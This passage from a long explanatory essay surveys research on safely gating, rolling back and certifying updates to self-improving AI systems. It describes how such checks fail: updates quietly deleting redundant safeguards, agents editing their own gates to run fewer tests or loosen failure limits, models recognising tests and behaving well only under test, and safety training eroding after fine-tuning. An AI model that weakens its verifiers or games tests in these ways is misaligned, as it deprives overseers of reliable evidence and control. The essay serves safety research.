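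An agent that keeps improving itself has no hundredth and last update, so nobody can divide 5% by the number of updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the formal proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and give each attempt a shrinking share of the total. If the total is δ, the k-th attempt gets

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The shares δ/[k(k + 1)] never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the sum becomes δ(1 − ½ + ½ − ⅓ + …). With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 1,216 tests on the hundredth attempt and 1,673 on the thousandth. The chance of ever accepting a bad update stays below 5%, even if the attempts aren't independent. Rejected attempts must use up their share too, because otherwise a system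 could resubmit a bad update until it passed by luck.

Wu and colleagues apply this budget to the harder question of whether the new version is better than the current one. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the gate records +1 when only the new version succeeds, −1 when only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Stopping as soon as the results look good inflates the number of false acceptances. One of their tests stays valid even then, because it treats the evidence as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction of it, for example half, on the new version each time. With half, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version isn't better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To be accepted, the first update must raise the stake to 40, which takes ten wins with no losses. The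 hundredth must raise it to about 202,000, which takes 31 wins with no losses.

Small improvements take a lot of evidence. For a simpler version of the test, with a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues show that it's enough to have

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true gain and 1 − β is the chance that the gate accepts it. To accept a gain of two percentage points 80% of the time, this formula gives about 51,000 tasks for the first update and 113,000 for the hundredth. Less conservative tests can manage with fewer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated robot-pushing experiment in which a conservative gate accepted no updates at all, while a gate that compared old and new results in pairs accepted 31.6% of them, at 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs where the robot kept learning, accepting every update worked better than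 either gate. A gate that is too strict can therefore cost more than the mistakes it prevents, at least where mistakes are cheap.

But lax testing also has drawbacks. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each and accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks. In 76.5% of these histories, the system adopted at least one change that brought no improvement. The researchers have tried their own gate on a real learning system only briefly, with an image classifier for which the gate accepted one update and rejected another.

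### Small losses and hidden losses

A limit on the chance of making even one mistake becomes very strict over a long series of updates. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent worse by more than a set tolerance. Their gate, TRUST, becomes less strict as accepted updates accumulate, since one mistake among fifty is a smaller share than one among five. It also lets a language model assign more of the error budget to promising candidate updates.

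Experiments on question-answering and programming benchmarks compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any update that scores higher than the current version. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted made the agent worse, against 2.78% with TRUST. The largest drop in performance from an earlier peak averaged about 5 percentage points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. TRUST also had the highest final gain, so more careful testing didn't slow improvement in these experiments.

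This kind of guarantee suits benchmark scores better than safety. If the limit is 5%, ten of the 200 updates an agent accepts may be harmful, and any one of them could be the lesson that refunds bring high ratings. A tolerance also lets small losses add up. With a tolerance of one point, twenty updates that each lower the score by 0.9 points could all pass and leave the agent 18 points worse. Researchers who study medical software call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that it occurred regularly under approval policies without error guarantees. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the current one would reveal the decline.

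Averages can also hide losses, since an update that fixes ten cases and breaks eight still raises the score by two. *SAGE* (2026) compares the versions before and after the update item by item, gives extra weight to cases that the update breaks, and accepts the update only if the gains reliably outweigh the losses. This reduced the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings, including one where it fell from 42.8% to zero, and gave the highest final score in all 20.

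An update can remove a safeguard without changing any test result. If two checks both block an unauthorised payment, an agent can delete one and still pass every payment test. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies how gates allow this loss of redundant safeguards. One gate it defines applies a stricter test to any update labelled as weakening a safeguard, requiring the new version to succeed in cases where the old one failed. Deleting the spare check produces no such successes, so the gate rejects the update. This works only if the update is labelled correctly.

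### Tests that went out of date

The statistics don't show what happens to an accepted version when the rules it has to follow change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that must have permission before they act. The four kinds of task were returning data from a user's session, writing files inside an allowed folder, using an approved tool, and acting with a simulated user's consent. Each test alternates requests with changes, such as someone withdrawing permission. The test environment records what the program does, so a program that takes an unauthorised action fails even if it returns nothing. A program that refuses every request also fails.

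Each history began with a correct program, which Zhang and colleagues call the founder. In every generation, a language model wrote two new versions, usually with instructions to make the program more efficient without weakening any permission rule. The gate then picked one of the versions that passed.

In the study of changing rules, a full permission check cost 12 units, while checking whether a permission token's version number had changed cost 1. A program could save money by remembering the last answer and running the full check again only when the version number changed. This shortcut passed every test. After four generations, the researchers changed the rules so that permission could also depend on a second permission further up a chain, or on how the organisation had classified the resource. Withdrawing the upstream permission didn't change the local version number, so a program using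 the shortcut kept acting after it had lost permission.

They ran 72 histories, 24 with each of three language models. The rule change made 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. The programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those written by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. All 72 founders remained correct because they ran the full check every time. The GPT programs had passed the complete test suite, and their results were valid for the old rules. In Weyns and Andersson's terms, the operational design domain had changed, and the evidence covered only the old one.

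Once the researchers added tests for the new rules, a simple loop that retested the running program in each generation soon repaired it. Other systems keep an archive of earlier programs and choose among them by score. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories with components from two such systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in service because of its old score until the experiment ended at the hundredth edit, although each archive contained a correct program. In one case, the unsafe program came from the third edit and had a recorded score of 0.108, but would have scored zero under the new tests. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were available throughout.

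When the researchers recalculated the scores with the new tests, the system immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit. With the recalculated scores, all 48 histories ended with programs that passed the expanded test suite. On a separate set of tests with new combinations of events, three of these programs were still unsafe and 43 were fully correct, compared with 25 unsafe and six fully correct under the old scores. One of the three unsafe programs stored a decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated decision for request B look current.

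It also matters which program the gate retests. When the researchers retested only the program that the language model would edit next, 22 of the 72 histories still ended with an unsafe program in service. When they retested the program about to run, the expanded suite found no such histories and the separate tests found two. This took 23% more test runs.

### What runs after a rejection

A gate can also detect that a program is failing and leave it running. If the current program and both new versions fail, many systems keep the current one because neither new version is better. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with falling back to the founder, using the same failed programs, proposals and test results for both. In each of the 14 cases where all three programs failed, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, and falling back to the founder restored safety.

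Recovery also depends on which program the language model edits next. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed code, compared with one when the model edited the founder instead. Stronger language models repaired nearly all the failures either way, but the fallback still protected users during the repair.

The main study followed 288 histories for 12 generations and shows the downside of these rules. The savings are reductions in the resources used by permission checks and other operations, and don't account for the resources used in testing.

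| Rule | Ended unsafe | Fully correct | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Runtime guard on every action | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to an earlier version that passes today's tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The first two rules used half the tests for three generations and the full set afterwards. The runtime guard stopped every unauthorised action, but 35 guarded programs still failed to do some of their permitted work, because a guard can block an action but can't perform one that the program omits. Two of the rules had no failures and kept most of the savings.

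The founder isn't always a safe fallback. In another 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement for receipts that no existing program, including the founder, met. A controller that pauses when no program passes was the only safe choice until the language model wrote a valid program, which took one generation in 23 histories and two in the remaining one.

Programs for these tasks are much easier to test than a general-purpose agent, because they are short, the rules are exact, and a computer can decide whether an action was permitted. The main test suite contained 24 event sequences. If these were a random sample of use, passing them all would rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so the suite works because its designers chose cases to cover every kind of event they knew about. Zhang and colleagues assume a correct starting program, a correct validator and rules that come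 from outside. The language models doing the editing never changed. They also tried the approach on customer-service conversations and found no clear increase in unauthorised actions as the agents evolved. The experiment therefore shows how failures persist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

### Undoing an accepted update

Any test will let some bad updates through, so people need a way to undo them later. For an update to a model's weights, this can be as simple as restoring a saved copy of the old weights. Changes to an agent's harness are harder to undo, because they can overwrite settings, add tools and open connections.

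*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to show that it can undo a change before the change becomes permanent. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the changed system contains only the 60, so the agent must first record the old value and whether the setting existed at all. EvoUndo makes the change in many simulated versions of the harness, runs the undo program in each, and compares the result with the original.

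An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of the changes improved the harness. Of these, 197 (41%) failed the undo check. Changes to settings rarely had this problem, but 75 of 100 changes to middleware, the chain of components that each request passes through in order, improved the harness and couldn't be reliably undone. Asking the model to repair its undo programs fixed none of the 197 at first, mainly because the available undo commands couldn't restore things like the order of a chain. With a richer set of commands, the model repaired 180.

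A simpler method worked better than EvoUndo where it applied. It saves the old values of whatever the change touched and puts them back. In a test with 300 tasks, a second, legitimate change followed the first, and the system had to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot always failed because it also wiped out the second change. When the two changes affected different parts of the harness, the simpler method succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When both changes affected the same part, the simpler method succeeded in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded on a case where the simpler method failed.

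The last result is discouraging for AI that changes its weights. Successive retraining runs adjust the same weights, so restoring those from before a bad update, like restoring the full snapshot, also loses everything the model learned afterwards. To undo only the bad update, developers would probably have to restore the earlier weights and repeat the later training.

Even a perfect rollback restores only the software. Sah and colleagues exclude outside services and say that irreversible effects need compensation, such as refunding a wrong payment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* makes the same point about robots, since a rollback can't repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper. It recommends limits on the trial period and a way to stop the trial before an update goes live. It also recommends restoring a compatible set of components together, because an old grasping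 routine may not work with a newer memory format. Wu and colleagues add that a system can't recover the resources it spent following a bad update, or the opportunities it would have found on another path.

### A MAPE loop in a deployed assistant

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a working improvement loop at the chip company NVIDIA, organised explicitly into monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. The managed system is NVInfo, an assistant available to more than 30,000 employees. A language model routes each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for company policies, holidays or the cafeteria menu. Other models rephrase the question, search documents and write the answer.

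Over three months, the team collected 495 answers that employees had marked with a thumbs-down. In 26 of them (5.25%), the router had chosen the wrong component. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. The team estimated from a sample of 250 that bad rephrasing caused another 3.2%, as when a model expanded "RESS", the real-estate department, into "Resource". They then trained smaller models to replace the large one for routing and rephrasing.

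| Step | Large model (70 billion weights) | Retrained small model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Routing: delay | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
| Rephrasing: accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing: delay | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Without retraining, the small model routed only 14% of questions correctly, so the training clearly worked. The accuracy figures are less certain than they look. The routing test used about 274 questions, giving a margin of error of roughly two points. The rephrasing test used about 500 questions that a larger model had generated from four real examples. If the two models made their mistakes independently, a difference of 3.7 points on that many questions could be due to chance. The speed gains are more certain. The two changes didn't address the causes of more than 90% of the complaints.

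The weights changed, but each model had a narrow task with answers that people could check. People also did much of the managing system's work by reading complaints, correcting labels and choosing what to retrain. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing a new version to a small group first and having a rollback procedure ready, though they give no figures on how often they needed either.

### Whether a system behaves in use as it did in the test

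All the numbers in this section depend on the tests being a fair sample of what the system will do in use. The users or their requests may change, as the permission rules did. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for approving a series of updates control the error rate only if the data keep the same distribution. An update may also cause the change. Sengupta notes that a deployed edit alters the conditions in which the gate will test it. For example, a customer-service agent that gives refunds more easily will attract more refund requests. His gate widens its margin of error when it detects a shift, but he doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

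Reusing the same tests is also a danger, because if the system sees which tests it failed, later updates can fit those tests and leave the underlying weakness in place. Fresh tests for every update avoid this but take more resources. TRUST reuses tests and subtracts an allowance for the resulting bias. Its guarantee holds only if this allowance, which someone sets in advance, is large enough.

A test is also a less reliable guide to how a system will behave in use if the system can tell that it's being tested. By late 2026, there was evidence that some leading models can recognise tests.

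Running more tests doesn't fix this. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in use, but recognises 90% of the tests as tests and never fails those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests, when the gate should give it only a 5% chance. If it recognises every test, it passes them all, whether there are 300 or 300,000. Such behaviour would be hard to hide in Zhang's short permission programs from someone who reads the code, but nobody can read a large model's weights in this way.

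Releasing an update to a few real users tests it in actual use, but it exposes those users to its failures and takes time. NVInfo receives about 2,000 different questions a week. If 5% of them went to a new version, collecting 300 answers would take three weeks, and someone would still have to judge whether each was right.

### Testing cost and the pace of change

Cursor retrains its coding model in about five hours. If it released every version, it would reach a hundred updates in three weeks and a thousand in seven months. At that pace, ruling out rare failures is a bigger obstacle than the error budget. Even the thousandth update needs fewer than 1,700 tests to rule out a 1% failure rate, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 for just one update would take 1,000 tests a minute for the whole five hours. A single coding test can take several minutes. A large company could pay to run the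 tests in parallel, but someone would still have to write tests that resemble real use and score the results.

The problem is worse for an agent that saves a note after every task, because running 300 tests for each note would take about 300 times as much work as the task that produced it. The agent could collect notes for a week and have the gate test them together. But if the batch fails, the gate must either discard the good notes with the bad or run more tests to find the bad ones. The agent also can't use the notes during that week.

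Zhang and colleagues compared the total cost of testing and running the programs with the cost of running only the founder. When each new version handled only one batch of work before being replaced, testing cost more than the improvements saved. For the fifth row of the table above, where every test runs from the start, the total was 63% of the founder's cost with 100 batches per version and 60% with 10,000. When a system changes more often, each version does less work to offset the cost of its tests.

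## Proving in advance that a whole range of weight changes is safe

An update gate has to test every new version of a system, and the tests get stricter as versions accumulate. Engineers could skip most of these tests if they could prove, before any learning, that every weight setting in some range is acceptable, because the system could then keep learning inside that range without further tests. The designers of the sensor network did something similar when they approved three radio settings, but weights vary continuously, so engineers would approve a range instead of a list.

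### How later learning undoes earlier evidence

Such a proof has to rule out catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns on the road in winter and then in summer, and must not lose the ability to drive in snow. The winter tests gave sound evidence, but only about the weights the car had then. If later learning has damaged its ability to drive in snow, this may go unnoticed until the next snowfall.

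Language models can lose their safety training in the same way. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but when someone else fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a special purpose, the refusals can weaken even if the new data contains nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this problem and tests remedies on models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) does the same for models with 3 to 8 billion. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that even a small amount of fine-tuning can have this effect. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training on a narrow task can lead to broad misalignment. Testing a model before an update can't rule this out, because *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that some models pass every standard black-box test and become severely misaligned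 after one benign update.

Several remedies reduce the loss. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a method called DER, which stores earlier examples and reuses them during the new training, gave the best balance of safety and usefulness. Another well-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) points out that this penalty doesn't cap the changes, so a strong enough reward on the new task can override it and degrade safety by any amount.

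### Safe updates and certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the penalty with a limit. Let θ stand for the current weights, D′ for any new data, and M for the method that turns the data into a weight change. A function φ measures how badly the model does on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method is a δ-safe update mechanism if, for every possible D′,

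E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where the average runs over examples (x, y) of the original task. "Every possible D′" is a strong condition, since it includes data that an attacker chose. On the other hand, the definition doesn't require the model to learn anything. A mechanism that never changes the weights satisfies it, provided the original model was good enough.

A certified update region is a connected set T of weight settings that contains θ and in which every setting keeps the average of φ at or below δ. With such a region, engineers can make any training method safe by projection, which moves any proposed weights outside T to the nearest point inside it. If T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, projection just clips each weight to its limits. Engineers don't have to verify the training method, just as they didn't have to verify the learned controller behind the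 braking guard.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently at (2, 1), and the engineers require

w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

The current weights give 4 and 3, so both requirements hold with room to spare. If each weight can move by up to r in either direction, the possible weights form a square around (2, 1). The lowest value of w₁ + 2w₂ in this square is 4 − 3r, which is acceptable up to r = 1. The lowest value of 2w₁ − w₂ is 3 − 3r, which is acceptable only up to r = 2/3. The largest certified square therefore has a half-width of 2/3, so w₁ can range from 1.33 to 2.67 and w₂ from 0.33 to 1.67.

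If training would move the weights to (3, 1), projection moves them back to (2.67, 1), even though (3, 1) gives 5 on both expressions and is safe. Every setting inside the square is guaranteed to be safe, but projection rules out many safe settings outside it.

Now the model learns another task, which adds the requirement −w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0. At (2.67, 1) the left side is 0.33, and at the worst corner of a square with half-width r it is 4r lower, so the new square's half-width can be at most 0.083. The weights must also stay inside the original square, and the two squares overlap in less than 1% of the original's area. The model would have to learn any further task within that overlap.

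Much of this loss comes from requiring a square centred on the current weights. A rectangle with w₁ between 1.33 and 2.67 and w₂ between 0.89 and 1.67 meets all three requirements and keeps 58% of the original square. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore let each weight have its own lower and upper limit. Engineers who still have the old test data can also reduce the loss by recomputing the region around the current weights. For the original two requirements alone, the largest square around (2.67, 1) has a half-width of 1.11 and contains the point (3, 1), which the old square excluded.

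Without that data, the range of weight settings the system may use can only shrink. Weyns and Andersson describe evolution as adding regions to the conditions a system can handle, but with certified weight regions, each new requirement rules out some of the remaining settings.

### Computing a region for a neural network

A real network's requirements are more complicated than two straight lines, so engineers need to bound its output over a whole box of weights. The usual method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. If the input is 2 and a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer takes that range as its input.

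At the end, each possible answer has a range of scores. Suppose the right answer scores between 3.1 and 4.0 and its closest rival between 1.5 and 2.8. The network then gets this example right for every weight setting in the box, since 3.1 is more than 2.8. If the rival could reach 3.2, the method would count the example as a possible error. The certified accuracy is the share of examples that the network is certain to get right for every setting in the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the method takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

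The ranges always contain the true result, but they can be much too wide. Suppose the network sends a value between 1.8 and 2.2 along two paths and subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval method gives −0.4 to 0.4 because it treats the two copies as independent.

To find a large box, an optimiser alternates between widening the limits and penalising any breach of the requirement. It uses a smoothed version of accuracy, because ordinary accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the optimiser no direction. The final certificate uses the true accuracy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that larger regions were not always better for learning the next task. In one run the region was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the best regions for learning had appeared early. The later growth seemed to go mostly to weights that hardly affected the output. Their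 program therefore saves several regions as it grows them and, during training, chooses the nearest one or the one that works best on the current data.

### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition concerns the average over all possible examples, but engineers only have a sample. For a property between 0 and 1, such as error rate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − β, the true average exceeds the average on N independent examples by no more than

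√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 95% on the sample guarantees a true accuracy of at least 91.1%. With 10,000 examples, the allowance falls to 1.2 points. The examples for this final check should be fresh, for the same reason that a gate needs fresh tests.

A certified region has an advantage over the update gate for a system that updates often. The gate uses part of its error budget on every attempted update. A certified region needs one sample and uses the same amount of error budget however many updates are made inside it, because the certificate already covers the worst weights in the region. Each new task still needs its own region and its own sample.

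### InterContiNet and its successor

Wołczyk and colleagues built the earlier system, InterContiNet. It gives each weight a range, trains inside it, and then shrinks the range until a chosen share of the training examples is certain to remain correct. Training on the next task must keep every weight within its remaining range. In one test on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the chosen share set at 95%, its accuracy on that task could never fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. With the share set at only 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but accuracy still stayed above 90% throughout, so the guarantee can be far below the accuracy seen in practice.

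A guarantee against forgetting also doesn't make a system good at learning. A small InterContiNet network learned handwritten digits two at a time, then had to tell all ten apart. Its accuracy averaged 40.7%, compared with 49.4% for the best method without a guarantee and 98.5% for a network that learned all the digits at once. Most of the other methods scored below 20%. Wołczyk and colleagues computed the guarantees on the training data, which they list as a limitation.

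Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to find the largest safe region of weights instead of shrinking a big one, and they add an allowance for the finite sample. They tested the method in four settings that differed greatly in how much of the model could change.

| Task | Model | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Two small convolutional layers and a dense layer | The whole network |
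| CIFAR-10, small photographs | ResNet18, pre-trained | The classifier at the end |
| Hate-speech detection | Embedding models from companies such as OpenAI and Voyage | One added linear layer |
| Sentiment of text in several languages | Embedding models, as above | One added linear layer |

On the digits and photographs, the new method was generally competitive with EWC and other methods that offer no guarantee. When the task stayed the same and only the images changed, it forgot less of the first digit task than the other methods did and had higher average accuracy on photographs. Its guaranteed minimum accuracy on photographs was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, which is normal for a worst-case figure. Learning to distinguish a growing number of photograph classes remained very hard for every method.

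In these comparisons, InterContiNet's ranges often became too narrow for further learning. It was also slower, taking 70 seconds to train on two digit tasks, compared with 43 for the new method and 16 for ordinary training.

The team trained a hate speech classifier on the Jigsaw comments, certified a region of weights for it, and then adapted it to five other datasets. On the new data, the adapted classifiers sometimes lost a little accuracy and sometimes matched or beat an EWC baseline. The certificate still guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on Jigsaw. Results were similar when the team adapted a sentiment classifier from English to other languages.

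The certificates can be restrictive even for a small network. In a test with two digit tasks, a network confined to its certified region reached only 20% on the second task. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised this to 39%. It rose to 73% when a small sample of the second task was used to choose which weights to leave free and the other 82.5% were frozen, though results varied widely between runs. The best result therefore depended on knowing roughly what the system would learn next, and open-ended learning is supposed to work without that knowledge.

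### A certified region for an agent's actions

*SafeAdapt*, which shares an author with *Provably Safe Model Updates*, applies the method to agents that choose actions. In its Frozen Lake test, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid without falling into holes. The agent first learns one map, then adapts to another with the holes in different places. The test checks whether it would still be safe on the first map.

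Anisimov and colleagues list every cell from which some move leads into a hole, and certify a region of weights for which the agent's most probable move is safe in every such cell. If three of the four moves are safe, for example, the network must give them more than three quarters of the probability. At least one safe move then has more than a quarter and the unsafe move has less, so the most probable move is safe.

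| Training on the new map | Dangerous cells handled safely, old map | Runs without an accident, old map | Goal reached, old map | Goal reached, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| With EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Inside the certified region | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The unrestricted agent still handled 88% of the dangerous cells correctly but almost always fell into a hole, because one mishandled cell on its usual path is enough to cause a fall. This is a good reason to certify every dangerous situation where possible. In the second environment, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the unrestricted agent also forgot some safe choices but still had no accidents on the old map.

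The proof has no sampling error because someone has listed all the dangerous states, which is possible for a grid but not for conversations. It also requires the agent always to take its most probable action, while chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. It guarantees safety, but not that the region contains a policy that reaches the goal. On larger grids, up to 8 by 8, the agents stayed safe on the old map, but at the largest size they did slightly worse on the new one.

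### What the certificate leaves out

Under all these guarantees, a property that people can measure stays within a limit on data like the data they already have. The region therefore meets the conditions for model-based verification in an unusual way, because it replaces the list of options and the network itself serves as the model. People still have to supply the requirement.

In the two-weight example, a certified weight setting violates a requirement added later. The corner (2.67, 0.33) of the original square meets both original requirements, so the certificate allows it. But it violates the third requirement, −w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 0, because the left side equals −1.67. The original calculation could not have excluded this corner, because it did not include the third requirement.

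A certificate of accuracy also does not rule out new abilities. The law firm's model in the Mint column learns to spot loopholes that criminals could exploit. A certificate that it still answers 95% of contract questions correctly would permit that change, as long as the weights stay in the region. A narrow region might happen to prevent the new ability from forming, but the certificate gives no reason to expect this.

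A hate-speech classifier could keep its certified 95% accuracy while its errors shift from scattered comments to comments about one small group. Certifying accuracy for each group would prevent this, but the certified region would be smaller. The guarantee also does not cover changes in the world, such as the new permission rules in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Within these limits, the guarantee is stronger than a gate's in one respect, because it holds before anyone has chosen the update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest it could support the change plans that medical regulators approve in advance.

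### Whether the method reaches large language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their approach can in principle accommodate arbitrarily large models, because projection works with any weights. They add that the resulting region may be useless, because the output ranges get looser as networks get deeper and wider. The early layers contribute most, since every later layer widens their ranges further. For example, if each layer made a range 50% wider, two layers would make it 2.25 times as wide and 30 layers about 190,000 times. To keep the output within bounds, the optimiser would have to allow almost no change to the early weights.

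Language models add a further difficulty, because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by one another. *FragileFlow* (2026) outlines a bound for such networks under weight changes and calls it "explicit but conservative". Anisimov and colleagues mention ways to compute tighter bounds, but these take more computation.

So far the language-model experiments avoid the problem by keeping the language model's weights fixed. In the hate-speech test, a large model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and only the small layer that took those numbers as input could change. The certificate for that layer is useful to a company that adapts a classifier every week, but it doesn't cover the changes Fan and colleagues let their model make, which could alter most of its weights. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a certified region for all the weights of a large language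 model.

One shortcut would be to find the weights responsible for safe behaviour, freeze them and let the rest change. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for finding such weights on models with up to 13 billion weights. They couldn't reproduce one method. With the others, they repeated the search using ten sets of harmful requests and measured how much the selected weights overlapped, where 1 means complete overlap. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell sharply when the researchers removed weights that ordinary tasks also needed. Either no well-defined set of safety weights exists or these methods can't find it, so freezing the weights they select offers little assurance.

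Other researchers use projection without a proof. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method that treats the difference between a model before and after its safety training as a "safety subspace", and projects later updates onto it if they stray too far. This is practical for large models, but *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining weights alone can't stop the model's internal activations from shifting. That objection would not apply to a certified region, because the interval calculation follows the activations through every layer, but the same calculation becomes too loose in a deep network.

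PAC-Bayes bounds, another kind of statistical guarantee, do reach large models. They limit how much worse a trained model does on new examples than on its training data. The bounds normally get weaker as the number of trained weights grows, but many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports informative bounds for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes them for safety classifiers with up to 8 billion. Such a bound could strengthen the evidence for a language model that serves as a runtime guard, like Slater's Adjudicator. But it applies to the model produced by a particular round of training, on the task used in that round. It doesn't define a range of future updates or limit what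 the model has forgotten.

The realistic use for certified regions is therefore in a large frozen model with a small part that keeps learning, where people can state what that part must continue to do. How much such a system can learn depends on what the frozen model already represents. Letting more layers learn would lift that restriction, but the bounds would then have to pass through those layers too, and the certified region would shrink.

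## When the system can rewrite its own verifier

The sensor network's managing system can change the power of every radio, but it can't change the limit on packet loss or the program that checks the loss against that limit. Designers of self-adaptive software rarely state this assumption, because an ordinary managing system can't violate it. An AI agent that edits files may well be able to. If the agent can edit the file that holds the requirement, the tests or the checking program, a change to the agent can also change what counts as a pass.

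### What every method keeps fixed

All the methods described so far rely on some part that the system must not be able to change.

| Method | What must stay fixed | An edit that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking before a switch | The requirement, the model and the model checker | Lower the required success rate from 0.99 to 0.98, so that "A then B" still passes after service A gets worse |
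| Runtime guard | The switch and the fallback | Move the braking point from 43.2 m to 40 m |
| Update gate | The tests and the error budget | Run fewer tests |
| Certified update region | The limits on each weight | Skip the projection step |
| Self-extending design domain | The evolution target | Shrink the target until the present design meets it |

An agent could make these edits without bad intentions. If it were told to cut the cost of testing, it could raise the gate's limit from a 1% failure rate, which takes 299 passes in a row to rule out, to 2%, which takes only 149. A gate that measures only how well the agent does its tasks will accept this edit, because the agent's answers haven't changed. After five such doublings, each of which saves money and passes the tests in force at the time, the limit is 32% and the gate runs only eight tests.

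In Sengupta's architecture, by contrast, every modification counts against an error budget that stays fixed.

### Proofs about code that changes itself

Self-modification alone doesn't prevent verification. Most program verification methods assume that code doesn't change while it runs, since a proof about line 10 may no longer hold if line 3 can overwrite that line. *Certified self-modifying code* (Cai, Shao and Vaynberg, 2007) drops that assumption. It treats instructions as ordinary data in memory, so its proofs can cover changes to instructions in the same way as changes to variables.

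Suppose a program contains an instruction that adds 1 to a counter, and an earlier instruction overwrites it with "add 2". To prove that the counter goes up by 2, we only need to show that the instruction's memory cell holds "add 2" when the processor reaches it.

In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen verified a just-in-time compiler, a program that writes machine code moments before running it. His proofs, checked by the theorem prover HOL4, include a model of the processor's instruction cache, which may still hold an outdated copy of an overwritten instruction. One version of the compiler writes all the machine code at once, and the other writes each piece when it is needed.

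The compiler can produce any number of programs, but it uses one fixed translation method, so a single proof about that method covers them all. The theorem prover also ran outside the compiler, which could not alter it. These results show that a fixed verifier can handle code that changes. An AI that rewrites its own harness follows no fixed translation method, and it may also be able to alter the verifier.

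### The Gödel machine

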